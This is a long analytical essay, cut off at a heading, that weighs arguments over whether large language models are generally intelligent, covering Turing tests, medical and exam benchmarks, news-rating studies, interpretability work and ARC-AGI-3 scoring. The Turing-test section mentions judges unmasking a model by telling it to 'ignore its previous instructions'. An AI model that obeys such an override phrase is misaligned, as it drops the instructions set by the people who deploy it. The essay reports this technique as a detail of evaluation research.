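Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that systems have passed the Turing test by exploiting "superficial conversational cues" and the gullibility of non-expert judges. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for clumsy English and gaps in its knowledge. At a 2014 event in London, it convinced about a third of the judges. The organisers announced that it had passed, because Turing had once predicted that machines would fool judges 30% of the time. Jones and Bergen used a much harder standard,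 which requires that judges be unable to tell the machine from a real person taking the same test.

Gullibility doesn't explain their result well. If the judges had believed everyone, they would have had to guess, and the machines would all have scored about 50%. Instead, the judges usually spotted ELIZA, and they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person almost three times in four. They must have noticed a difference between the two and misread it. Judges who knew more about LLMs were not consistently more accurate. An earlier online study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), found that both this knowledge and practice helped. Neither study specifically recruited experts, so a panel of them might do better.

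The charge about superficial cues fits much better. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited writing style, which the persona prompt had specified in detail. The most accurate judges said something bizarre to see what would happen, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

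Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person each time. They also think it matters little whether the model or the prompt writer deserves the credit, since a model that can take on any role is flexible in an important sense. That is a reasonable defence of GPT-4.5 as an imitator. But the model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both prompts, and its score doubled when it was told to hide some of what it knew. With the plain prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. An intelligent system can therefore easily fail this test, which Jones and Bergen themselves call a test of humanlikeness, and passing it depends heavily on things other than intelligence.

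The format of a Turing test also affects its result. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to a single partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%, but they recognised real people only 67% of the time. Having judges compare two partners side by side, as in 2025, at least prevents a generally suspicious or trusting judge from distorting the result.

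Chen and colleagues rely on the Turing test only to show basic literacy and adequate conversation. Anyone can confirm those by reading a few transcripts, so the test's weaknesses barely weaken the essay's argument. The evidence for depth is in the expert tier, where the errors are different.

### Medical questions without the pictures

In 2018, researchers found that a neural network trained to recognise skin cancer was more likely to call a mark malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. According to The Yale Review, doctors had often photographed malignant marks next to a ruler. The network got many answers right by using this shortcut, which would not work in a clinic that didn't use rulers.

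Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, looked for shortcuts in six newer models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. The response uses this study as its main evidence that high scores hide fragile abilities. The researchers removed or changed parts of multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, NEJM and JAMA. The questions combine a short case description with medical images. Three of the experiments used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would score 20% on these questions.

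| Change to the questions | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, 175 questions that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, image present | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Options reordered, no image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, image present | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, no image | 37.7% | 20.0% |
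| Image swapped to make a different option correct (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The 37.7% is the clearest sign of a problem, because it should have been close to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini also scored between 33% and 38% without the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mainly because it often declined to answer, as a careful doctor would. The models may have memorized some of the questions, many of which are online. The answer options also seem to have helped, since GPT-5's score fell to the level of guessing when the researchers replaced all the wrong ones. Exam writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which can reveal which one is right.

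A high score on these benchmarks overstates how well a model reads medical images. GPT-5 gained almost 29 points from having the images, so the experiment doesn't show that models ignore them. It also shows that the two benchmarks test different skills. Clinicians who reviewed them concluded that most of the JAMA questions can be answered from the text, which explains why removing the images mattered so little there. Treating both benchmarks simply as tests of image-based diagnosis is therefore a problem of construct validity, regardless of which model is tested.

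The response's next claim is that the models "become unstable under minor distribution shifts", meaning small changes in the kind of question. When the models had all the information, the results for reordering the answer options don't support this. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored two to five points higher, GPT-4o hardly changed, and o4-mini lost about three points. With 175 questions, five points is only eight or nine answers, so chance could explain all these changes. Individual answers may still have changed in both directions without affecting the total. Gu and colleagues give more weight to the falls after reordering without the image, but these were also small. The three leading models lost seven to eleven answers, and o4-mini's score stayed the same.

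Swapping the image had a much larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%, o4-mini from 71.7% to 37.5%, and o3 from 76.7% to 52.5%, while GPT-4o rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The drops are consistent with models having partly memorized which answer goes with which question. But the change to the questions is substantial, since a new image means a new patient with a new diagnosis. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Doctors' scores on the same 40 questions would help show how much of the drop came from harder images.

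The researchers also read the models' explanations and found descriptions of features that were not in the image, sometimes in support of a correct answer. This supports the response's remark about fluent but flawed reasoning. The response omits the study's finding that newer models did better than older ones even under the stricter conditions, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign of real but modest progress. None of the experiments took place in a hospital. They show that the benchmark is a poor guide to clinical skill, but they do not establish how good the models' clinical skill is.

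Some of the fragility in the 2025 study evidently persisted in newer tests, but it varied a great deal with the model and the task. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on cases reworded to add emotion, contradictions or other complications. Emotional wording cut GPT-5's score on one index by 39%. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgment. But all four models remained good at recognising which cases were urgent, and changed only about 5% of those judgments.

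### Exams designed for people

A few exam questions can reveal whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if LLMs misunderstand concepts in ways people never do.

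They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. One rule, f*, is correct. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that only the correct rule, out of all the rules people actually hold, would answer perfectly. In symbols, S is a keystone if, for every human interpretation f,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

An LLM might apply a rule that no human would use, one that gives right answers on the test questions and wrong answers elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

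"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams designed for people are valid for LLMs only if LLMs misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Its formal result shows only that the exams are valid if this condition holds, which is a weaker claim. An exam would also work if LLMs had misunderstandings that people don't have and the questions happened to catch them. A good record with human students isn't enough to show that a particular exam does this, so it has to be checked. The Yale Review similarly points out that human tests rest on hidden assumptions, such as that nobody taking them has memorized large parts of the internet.

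Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology to see how common the problem is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also classified about 28% of examples incorrectly, which the researchers reported as a 55% failure rate because they doubled the raw error rate so that guessing would count as 100%.

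A LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that many students can recite a definition they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. This is a serious gap because the study's argument depends on people not failing in this way. The post's author also halves all the failure rates to undo the paper's doubling, but the paper doubled only the classification rates, so the two 40% figures stand. Even with the lower figures, the author accepts the results as some evidence that LLMs generalise badly, and doubts that people would do as poorly.

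Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with understanding. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to say whether it was an example of that concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. But in another experiment, where models had to answer new questions about a concept and then mark their own answers, reasoning models did no better than the others.

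These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates may be much lower now, but the argument about exams doesn't depend on them. It is strongest against tests of facts and definitions, which a model can learn from text without being able to use. It is weaker against Olympiad problems, because solving one already requires applying concepts to a case.

### New questions and equal preparation

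The simplest defence against contamination is to use questions that a model can't have seen. Olympiad organisers write new problems every year, so a model tested on them straight away can't have memorised the answers. It may have trained on decades of earlier problems, but human contestants practise on those too. This makes the gold medals cited in the essay better evidence than a score on an old public benchmark. Keeping questions private has the same advantage and lasts longer, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified.

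Writing new test questions leaves some problems unsolved. If the wrong options on a medical exam give away the right answer, next year's exam will have the same flaw. A company can still choose which results to announce, and its model may be much better at exam questions than at anything else. Some newer tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, reduce the advantage of practice by using unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

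The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study of test practice, defends benchmarks on different grounds. Quanta Magazine introduced an interview with him by saying that he considers them "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable" (*He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Hardt lists the standard complaints, including that benchmarks invite gaming and mislead people who compare machines with humans. He accepts them all, but points out that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning for decades and asks how.

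He answers that benchmarks rank models well even though the scores are unreliable. In the 2010s, researchers competed to classify the photographs in a collection called ImageNet. A model's accuracy could change a lot on a different set of photographs, but the models that did better on ImageNet usually did better elsewhere too. Researchers later built a deliberately messy alternative, ImageNot, trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and got the same ranking.

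Hardt thinks LLMs have made benchmarks harder to rely on. Developers train them on huge collections of text, so outsiders don't know how well each model has been prepared for a given test. Researchers also combine many tests into a single ranking, and adding a few weak models to the list can change the order at the top. As models overtake the people who mark their work, developers are using other models as judges, and these favour their own answers. Statistical corrections help, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

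Unequal preparation, at least, has a remedy. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without the training, the average tau was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks on average ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With the training, it rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

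None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which is small by current standards. The method also measures what a model could do after special preparation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary testing is still useful for measuring what a model can do without that preparation, which is closer to flexibility in the sense used in the response.

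Hardt's defence therefore supports the claim that this year's models are better than last year's. It gives less support to Chen and colleagues, who have to show that the best models are good enough to count as generally intelligent, because a ranking of models doesn't show how good that is. They could add people to the ranking, but researchers have no way to prepare a person and an LLM equally for a test, as they can with 61 models by retraining them.

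## Whether the same answers show the same thinking

A test score shows which answers a model gave, but not how it arrived at them. The response's title, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, is a claim about that process. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that an LLM can match a person's answers by becoming very good at reproducing human output, but that no amount of this skill is intelligence.

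### Three meanings of "statistical approximation"

The phrase could refer to how developers train a model, how closely its output resembles human writing, or what the network computes when it answers.

In the main stage of training, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its error at that point is

−log₂ P(actual next token)

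and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the average error. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance has an error of 1, and one that gave it 1% has an error of about 6.6. This is a statistical procedure by anyone's standards. But suppose the passage reads "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model reduces its error by giving "Austin" a high probability, and it makes no difference to the procedure whether the model memorised the sentence, associated two words, or worked out the state and then its capital.

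Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore accepts that next-token prediction describes the training, but not that it fully describes the resulting system. Lin points out that later training, on worked examples and on people's preferences, changes the same internal numbers. What a system can do also depends on its tools. A model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The databases supplied much of the knowledge, so the result is little evidence of what the network itself had learned, but it shows that the training method is a poor guide to what a finished product can do.

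"Approximation" accurately describes the output but doesn't indicate how far the resemblance extends. A student who gives the examiner's answers to last year's forty questions has approximated the examiner on those questions. If the student could do the same for any question, an employer would hardly care that it was an approximation.

The phrase could also mean that the network has learned only which words tend to go together. That would be a serious argument against general intelligence, because associations in old text are a poor guide to new problems. But it is a claim about what happens inside the network, and the training method doesn't establish it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, come close to assuming that it does. They write that LLMs track "patterns of co-occurrence, association, and continuation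 in text", and that adding data and parameters does not change the underlying computation. A larger model may have the same architecture as a smaller one and still compute something different, because what a network computes depends on the numbers that training gives it, much as the same laptop can run a chess program or a spreadsheet.

They also describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, in which each step picks the next token with a probability that depends on the text so far. The mathematics is correct, but it applies to every source of text. The probability of any passage of n tokens is

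P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

and this holds for a novelist at a keyboard too. Nobody would conclude that the novelist has no beliefs. The walk describes the form of the output and leaves open where the probabilities come from, which is the point in dispute.

### Rating the news

The response's main evidence that people and LLMs judge differently is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Quattrociocchi's own group in Rome. The researchers gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the models' verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on accuracy, transparency and editorial standards.

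A smaller experiment compared a model with people. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in the subject chose five of six criteria and ranked them. Each then looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, and answered yes or no to the question "Is this website reliable?" Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. Some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison covers 27 outlets.

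| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Six models, on outlets NewsGuard rates unreliable | Agreed on 85% to 97%, depending on the model |
| Six models, on outlets NewsGuard rates reliable | The two strictest models rejected 32% and 35% |
| Untrained people against NewsGuard | No meaningful agreement |
| Gemini agents, on outlets people called reliable | Rejected 77% |

Nearly all the people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently ranked openness about ownership among their top three criteria, while people often put it last or left it out and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

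The model and the untrained people did use different criteria, but this hardly counts against the model. Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers also look into who owns a site, and the untrained people's verdicts were almost unrelated to the professionals'. On this task, the untrained people, rather than the model, seem to have relied on surface impressions.

Although people and the model both put accuracy first, Loru and colleagues think the people were probably reasoning about content, whereas the model was following word associations from its training. As evidence, they cite the keywords that the six models gave as reasons in the larger study, but they don't describe a similar analysis of keywords from people. The shared first choice alone can't show that the two groups reasoned differently.

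Better evidence comes from a variation in which the models saw only an outlet's web address. On a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, Gemini's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78 and the GPT model's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could evidently score almost as well from an outlet's reputation, without reading the page. Loru and colleagues are right to see this as a possible sign of recall. But a person who recognised a famous newspaper's name might do the same, and nobody tested people on addresses alone.

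Quattrociocchi and colleagues write in the response that models in the study "often matched human evaluators in their final classifications". They also write that people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgment when the evidence was mixed, while models stayed confident even when the input signalled uncertainty. The article in PNAS reports neither result. The models agreed closely with NewsGuard's experts, but the agents rejected most of the outlets that ordinary people trusted. The participants had to answer yes or no, and the article describes no confidence rating, no option to withhold a verdict, and no condition in which the researchers flagged evidence as uncertain. The study therefore doesn't support the response's most concrete example of flawed machine judgment.

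In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how logical comments on news headlines were and how confident they were in those ratings. In some conditions, labels identified the comments' author as a human, an AI or a combination of the two. These labels biased people's judgments more than the models'. A human author doesn't make an argument more valid, so the models' different way of judging was better in this case.

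An article in Scientific American about a similar exercise with headlines says that models match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning", which is a stronger claim than the PNAS study makes. But the models and the people both put factual accuracy first, so their stated reasons are at least somewhat alike. It is harder to tell whether either group actually relied on the reasons it gave.

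### Epistemia and the seven fault lines

Loru and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces checking. For example, someone who uses a search engine to find out whether a food supplement is safe has to compare a list of pages, but a chatbot gives them one fluent paragraph, and they may stop there, feeling that they now know the answer.

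Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc develop the idea and add that epistemia does not depend on error rates and persists even when the system is accurate. That makes it a warning, and quite possibly a good one, about how people and institutions use LLMs. But epistemia can't be evidence that LLMs are unreliable, since by definition a system that made no errors could still cause it.

The three authors trace epistemia to seven differences between human and machine judgment, which they call fault lines.

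| Fault line | How they describe people | How they describe LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Perceive objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
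| Causality | Reason with causal models | Follow correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Judge with something at stake | Predict text with nothing at stake |

Some of these comparisons are lopsided. Tokenization only puts text into the network's input format, and any interpretation happens in later layers, so it isn't comparable to the whole of human perception. Models also differ from humans in grounding, motivation and value, but an alien could lack human senses, emotions and stakes and still be very good at solving new problems.

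Causality and metacognition matter more, because a system that can't tell causes from correlations will go wrong when circumstances change, and one that can't tell when it is guessing will be unsafe to rely on. The two sides set different standards for causality. In a passage that the philosopher Ali Hasan quotes at Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues say that a system has a world model if it can "predict what would happen if circumstances differed". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc want the system to construct a causal model internally. Yet their evidence that LLMs don't do this is a drop in performance on unseen and hypothetical causal relationships, which is the kind of evidence that Chen and colleagues would accept.

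The three authors overstate their case when they write that LLMs "lack metacognition entirely" and cannot refrain from judging. In the medical tests by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o often declined to answer when the necessary image was missing. This shows that a model need not answer every question it receives, though it doesn't prove that the model monitors its own knowledge. The three authors seem to accept this later, when they recommend testing whether and when a system expresses uncertainty, asks for missing information or refuses to answer.

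Their example for grounding is sarcasm, which they say models often miss because text leaves out tone of voice and facial expression. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a comparison with 1,907 people in which GPT-4 did at least as well as people on irony, hints and false beliefs, and fell short only at recognising faux pas. It also cites a study in which six models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for people. These were written tests, so they don't show how a model would cope with a face-to-face conversation, but they do suggest that a system can learn more about feelings from text than the fault lines would imply.

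The paper's conclusion also creates a difficulty for the response. The paper, which Quattrociocchi and Capraro co-authored in December 2025, concludes that the relevant divide is between agents that form and test beliefs and systems that only simulate this, rather than between "intelligent" and "unintelligent" systems. In February 2026, they cited the same paper to argue that LLMs lack general intelligence.

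### What the pigeons learned

The pigeon example in the response comes from a 1964 experiment by Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland, in which pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, pecking a key to signal a person.

*Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) extended the work to trees, water and one particular woman, who was photographed from time to time for about a year. Eleven pigeons each saw 80 slides in a daily session. About half the slides showed the subject being tested, and pecking at those could earn food. The pictures of water ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to a small puddle, and the pictures without trees included celery and a vine on a wall.

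After about 75 sessions, the researchers ran ten with new pictures only. They calculated how likely a bird was to peck faster at a picture of the right kind than at one of the wrong kind, where guessing would give 50%. The average was about 85% for trees and 79% for both water and the woman, much the same as in sessions that included familiar pictures. Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that the birds' principles of classification approximated our own, "at least in complexity". The response uses their work to support a less generous conclusion.

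The response's caution is still justified. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* notes, in discussing later work on monkeys, that pictures in a category like "human" look much alike, so an animal may be able to sort them without abstraction. Aust and Huber, in *The role of item- and category-specific information*, repeated the experiment with people and then showed pigeons scrambled versions of the pictures. The birds relied on small, local features rather than the overall arrangement. A pigeon can therefore sort the photographs correctly without recognising the shape of a person.

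But Aust and Huber discovered this by watching pigeons peck. The pigeons sorted new photographs correctly, which they could have done by relying on either the whole figure or its details. Aust and Huber then scrambled the pictures, which would affect a bird relying on the whole figure differently from one relying on details, and the pigeons' behaviour showed which they were using.

The pigeons also had only one task, which Herrnstein and colleagues' birds practised for at least 120 sessions. The experiment is a good reason not to infer a broad ability from success at one narrow task. It is a weaker reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' inference from success at many different tasks, because a trick for spotting people in photographs doesn't help with translation or algebra. But an LLM could in principle learn a separate trick for every familiar task during training, so the comparison with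 pigeons still gives some reason for doubt unless the tasks include some that the training didn't cover.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block imagined a machine that uses a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any typed test within that limit without thinking, so intelligence can't consist of good answers alone and must depend partly on how they are produced.

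At Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin makes this argument against Chen and colleagues, adding that the only intelligence belongs to the people who filled in the table. Another commenter asked whether he would ever count a system as intelligent purely for its performance, if the results were good enough and its methods were very unlike ours. Maudlin replied, "No, of course not." Such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks this doesn't matter because the argument is about what intelligence is, not what anyone could build.

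This works as an argument about the concept of intelligence, because anyone who defines intelligence by output alone has to accept that the table is intelligent, as Legg and Hutter came close to doing. But the size of the table matters a great deal when the question is whether a real system is intelligent. Suppose that only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a text. There would still be 10¹⁰⁰ different passages of 100 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, which is about 10⁸⁰. A model with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable numbers cannot hold a separate reply for each passage, so it has to reuse the same parts to produce different answers. In Lin's words, training does not produce "a table of canned completions". Good answers from a system of limited size are therefore evidence that it isn't using such a table, but they are not yet evidence that it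 thinks.

Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good output without being bigger than the universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. The table and an LLM also differ in who gets credit for the answers. Whoever wrote the table must already have known a good reply to everything, whereas an LLM's developers often can't answer the questions it answers.

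John Searle's Chinese room argument is harder to dismiss on grounds of size. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and follows written rules for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. The rules can be as compact and clever as anyone likes, and the man still understands no Chinese. Hasan notes that Chen and colleagues' account of world models conflicts with this argument and that they do not address it. They could reply that the man is only one part of the system, as a neuron is only one part of a brain. People have argued about that reply since 1980, and nothing about LLMs settles it. But Searle accepted that the man could answer the questions and denied only that he understood them. Someone who defines general intelligence as the ability to solve new problems can therefore accept Searle's argument and still think that LLMs are generally intelligent.

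### A mechanism that is already known

Vannacci's letter bases its case on real LLMs rather than an imaginary machine. Vannacci objects that Chen and colleagues judge people and LLMs by their output, as if both were black boxes. In Vannacci's view, only the human mind is one, because text prediction already explains what LLMs do. To establish artificial general intelligence, Vannacci argues, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

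No computer could ever meet that condition, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism, whether the program is a calculator or a machine far cleverer than any human. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but no AGI could pass the proposed test. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would have a sufficient explanation of human behaviour too, and the same reasoning would imply that nobody had ever been intelligent. We wouldn't accept that conclusion. Vannacci answers that human intelligence is the phenomenon the concept comes from, so nobody needs to infer it. This exempts people from the argument but doesn't explain why a known mechanism should count against anything else.

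The argument also conflates explaining why something works well with explaining how it works. Natural selection explains why eagles see well, since eagles that saw badly left fewer young, but we can't learn from it that the eye has a lens or how the brain detects movement. Likewise, token prediction explains why an LLM tends to produce good continuations, but not how it produces them. Vannacci concedes that the internal complexity of LLMs "makes it difficult to retrace the steps that produce the outputs". The argument is about those steps, and researchers have begun to retrace some of them.

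### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. One of the most detailed attempts is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made up of features that each respond to something recognisable, such as a place or a rhyme. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked these findings by altering features in the real model.

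In one of their examples, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence would have had no middle step to replace. In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Although it produced one token at a time, it had selected an ending for the second line before writing any of it. Features for the word "rabbit" were already active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

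They also found that features producing an "I don't know" response are active by default, and that other features, which respond to familiar names, switch them off. Some invented answers seem to arise when a name is familiar enough to switch off that response but the model has little other information about it. This check is crude, since recognising a name is different from having the answer, but it bears on metacognition because it is an internal signal of the kind that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc say LLMs don't have.

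The results on arithmetic give some support to both sides. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the answer and another to work out its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. It gave the answer and explanation a schoolchild would give but used a different process, which is what the response warns about. The result also casts some doubt on the method of Loru and colleagues, who use the models' stated criteria and keywords as clues to how the models judge.

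Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark looked at addition in three smaller models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also from 2025. They found that the models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. Each circle contributes a pair of values,

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

with T equal to 2, 5, 10 or 100. The circle for T = 10 works like a clock with ten hours. The number 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9, and moving nine hours on from 6 brings the hand to 5, the last digit of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark altered these representations and confirmed that the models depended on them, although they could not account for every step. Nobody programmed the clocks. They emerged from training on text.

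Neither study shows that LLMs have general intelligence. A pocket calculator also has an orderly method of adding, and the essay uses it as an example of something without general intelligence. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a two-step question about Texas is much simpler to trace than a page of legal reasoning. But the studies do rule out the general claim that statistical training can produce nothing but word association, because in these cases it produced intermediate steps, planning and a working method of arithmetic.

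### When a different process matters

The response concludes that behavioural similarity alone "provides no insight" into whether a system's processes support judgment, error correction or reliable generalisation. Taken literally, this is wrong, because reliable generalisation is itself a pattern of behaviour, and we test for it by giving a system new cases. The response's own evidence is also behavioural. Loru and colleagues compared rankings and verdicts, and another study it cites found that LLMs playing the part of social media users exaggerate people's most noticeable traits. The response credits cognitive psychology with the insight about hidden processes, but cognitive psychologists mostly study those processes by measuring errors and response times.

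A narrower version of the claim is true. If two processes would give the same answers on a test, the test can't show which one a system uses, however many times the system passes. Tests of whether a system matches people on a fixed set of familiar questions may have this problem. The remedy is to choose questions on which the processes would give different answers, as Aust and Huber did with their scrambled pictures. All four kinds of test that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc recommend do this. They include asking what would follow from an intervention and breaking a correlation that held in the training data.

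A difference in process always counts against human-like intelligence, but only sometimes against general intelligence. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have, and attributes only the functional kind to LLMs. That is enough for Chen and colleagues' claim that LLMs have reached a human level, since LLMs could have reached it by a different route from humans. Maudlin and Vannacci disagree because they think the concept of intelligence includes something about how humans do it. Experiments can't refute a decision about what a word means, but on their view no level of performance could ever count, as Maudlin's answer to the other commenter shows. The Marcus response can't rely on this view because it identifies missing flexibility and reliability as the real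 problem.

By that standard, a different process is a defect when it will make the system fail. The skin-cancer network that relied on rulers was right as long as doctors kept putting rulers in the photographs, and anyone who knew how it worked could have predicted where it would fail. A model that adds with clocks uses a method unlike the one taught in school, but that alone is no reason to expect it to get the next sum wrong.

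## Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Testing a system on unfamiliar tasks is a more direct way to find out where it will fail. ARC-AGI-3, which François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests systems on 135 small video games that come without instructions.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the player has to explore, work out the rules, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols (green never means "go"), so the only useful background knowledge is basic, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. The first level of each game is easy, and later ones combine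 what the player has learned.

The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Beyond the opening levels, random button-pressing almost never works.

This is close to the dynamic test that Legg and Hutter wanted in 2007, in which the subject has to learn during the test. It also meets part of Will Conner's demand at Daily Nous, because the player must discover the goal, although a designer has already chosen it.

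### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a person. In *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that learn unknown environments, the formula for one level amounts to

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system took. A system that needs 20% more actions than the baseline gets 69%, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them.

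Later levels carry more weight, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, a system that finishes only the first three levels gets at most 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice the baseline number of actions, it gets 10%. The final score is the average over all games.

To set the baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. The foundation adopted the median after launch, which raised human and AI scores slightly, according to *ARC-AGI-3 human baseline now means median, not outlier*.

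The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. In the LessWrong post *momom2's shortform*, momom2 accuses the foundation of choosing its measures to guarantee high human scores, and says the result is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best human. The second claim is overstated, since the baseline is a middling player among those who finished, and slower play still earns some credit. But 100% is a poor pass mark for general intelligence because most people would miss it, which is the reason Chen and colleagues give.

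### From half a percent to 100%

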